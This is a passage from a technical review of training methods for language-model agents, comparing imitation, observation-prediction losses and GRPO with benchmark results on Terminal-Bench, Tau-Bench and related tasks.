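To see how the losses interact, Zhang and colleagues saved checkpoints during both kinds of training. At each checkpoint they calculated the gradient of the action loss, g_act, and the gradient of the observation loss, g_obs, on the same 256 held-out transcripts. The cosine between them is

c = (g_act · g_obs) / (‖g_act‖ ‖g_obs‖).

For a small step of size η against the action gradient, the observation loss changes by approximately −η c ‖g_act‖ ‖g_obs‖. If c is positive, learning to imitate also improves prediction. If c is negative, improving one makes the other worse. If c is zero, a small step on one leaves the other roughly unchanged.

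At the start, c was 0.83, so the imitation and prediction losses would have updated the model in similar ways. Within the first 10 to 20 of the 781 updates, c fell to the level of measurement noise and stayed there. The early agreement may have come largely from features that all the transcripts share, such as their format, which the model could learn quickly from either loss.

The losses were therefore close to independent for most of training, not in direct conflict, so imitation could no longer reduce the prediction error as a side effect. By the end of action-only training, the observation gradient was about 41 times as large as the action gradient, because the model had fitted the actions but not the replies. With ActObs, this ratio stayed near 0.5.

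Action-only imitation also made the model worse than the base model at predicting most of each reply on 300 held-out transcripts. If the updates for actions and replies were exactly independent, training on actions would not cause this to first order, but small effects can accumulate over hundreds of steps. ActObs improved prediction. Part of the improvement came from a fixed header at the start of every reply, but the model also got better at predicting error messages and other output.

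These measurements show that imitation can erase knowledge about the environment and that a prediction loss can preserve it. They don't show that the agent uses this knowledge to choose commands, and the erasure tests on Fast-WAM showed that a policy can hold such information but barely use it.

### Exploration or foresight

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain after GRPO mainly to exploration. Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a model's probability on a few successful approaches. The ActObs model spread its probability more evenly over possible next tokens, with an average entropy of 0.779 per token against 0.716 for the action-only model. The difference was small at the start of a command and larger further on, where the agent chooses options and file paths. GRPO also changed the ActObs model less than the action-only model.

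More randomness alone does not reproduce the benefit. Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the action-only model until its entropy matched ActObs's. Its pass@k scores changed by at most 0.7 points, and it solved no additional tasks. So the particular alternative actions that ActObs keeps available seem to matter.

For example, one task required the agent to start a virtual machine, a simulated computer, so that a user could log in. The default 128 MB of memory was too little. The ActObs agent tried twelve launch commands, varying the memory and other settings, before one with 1,024 MB worked. No other policy in the comparison solved the task.

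This looks more like persistent searching than foresight. The agent tried 512 MB and 1,024 MB, then went back to 128 MB. It had apparently already launched the machine once with the settings that later worked, then stopped it. An agent that could predict the effect of too little memory should have needed fewer attempts. In a blinded review of 12 successes on tasks where the methods differed, eight came from attempts that followed the same general procedure but whose failures were less alike. Two came from trying different parameter values and two from persistence.

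The trade-off at 8B also suggests that foresight is not the explanation. A better model of consequences should help an agent choose well on its first attempt, but pass@1 fell. In Che and colleagues' ALFWorld test with listed actions, correct prediction targets had a small advantage over mismatched ones, but it had disappeared by eight attempts. Their coin-flip rewards also raised pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of websites shown as screenshots.

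Those experiments started from models without the imitation stage, so they do not show what caused the gains from ActObs. The 4B model also improved at pass@1, so the gains may come from better decisions as well as broader exploration. The most useful missing experiment is to run GRPO on a model trained to predict the wrong replies while receiving the correct ones as input.

### Prediction losses inside reinforcement learning

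Other methods use a prediction loss while the agent learns from its own attempts. These methods are not pure imitation, because the agent practises in the environment and usually receives rewards. Their training data also changes as the agent improves, because it reaches new situations and gets different replies to predict.

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) adds an observation loss with weight 0.05 to GRPO. A failed attempt gives GRPO little information about what to change, but the model can still learn to predict the environment's replies. Adding this loss raised an 8B model's pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.70% to 5.17% without expert demonstrations.

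Most of that advantage disappeared when the model had first learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations. GRPO then reached 7.64% and ECHO 7.87%. When Zhang and colleagues added the ECHO loss to GRPO after their own action-only imitation, the 8B model's pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 9.6%. Demonstrations may already supply much of what the agent would otherwise learn from predicting replies.

When the weight on the prediction loss was too high (λ = 0.2), some ECHO runs collapsed into repetitive behaviour that produced replies that were easy to predict but useless for the task. An imitation learner trained on fixed transcripts can also neglect its actions, but its behaviour cannot make its training data easier to predict.

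Another response is to predict only some of the environment's replies, or only parts of them. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) applies the loss only to selected steps. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects parts of each reply with a method called DGS-WM. For an agent that answers questions by searching documents, DGS-WM splits each search result into sentences and scores each one by how likely the agent's next response would be if the agent had read only that sentence. Sentences with unusually high scores become prediction targets, and the loss gives less weight to targets the model already predicts well.

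A 1.7B model averaged 18.9% accuracy on questions that need several searches when trained with GRPO, 17.7% with the ECHO loss added and 22.1% with DGS-WM. More than half of the gap between the last two comes from one collection of only 125 questions. Without that collection, GRPO and ECHO are nearly equal and DGS-WM still leads by more than two points. This result supports Cai and colleagues' argument that researchers should judge a prediction target by the decisions it improves. But a sentence can score highly for supporting the agent's next response even when that response is wrong.

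*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SELF, a method that uses no rewards. A slowly updated copy of the model is given the outcome of an action and re-evaluates the action. The policy learns to match the copy's word probabilities without being given the outcome. The policy also learns to predict the outcome. The paper calls this feedback modelling, but the targets are tool outputs and other replies from the environment, so it is a form of next-observation prediction.

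On Tau-Bench, the prediction loss raised a 4B model's success rate over four attempts from 29.4% to 38.7%. The copy also improved, which suggests that learning to predict outcomes made it better at using them in hindsight. Training on prediction alone lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 20.1%. Like the terminal agents, the model needed a separate loss to learn how to act.

The method closest to FOSSIL's feedback prediction is RLTF, from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An 8B model attempts a problem, receives a written critique from a much larger model and tries again. An auxiliary loss also trains it to predict the critique from the problem and its first attempt. At test time, the model gets only one attempt and no critique.

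This version solved 88.0% of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With the same two-attempt training but no prediction loss, the model solved only 35.2%, so reading critiques alone was not enough. The gains were much smaller on mathematics problems. The critiques may also have conveyed some of the larger model's reasoning, which a bare error message from a terminal could not do.
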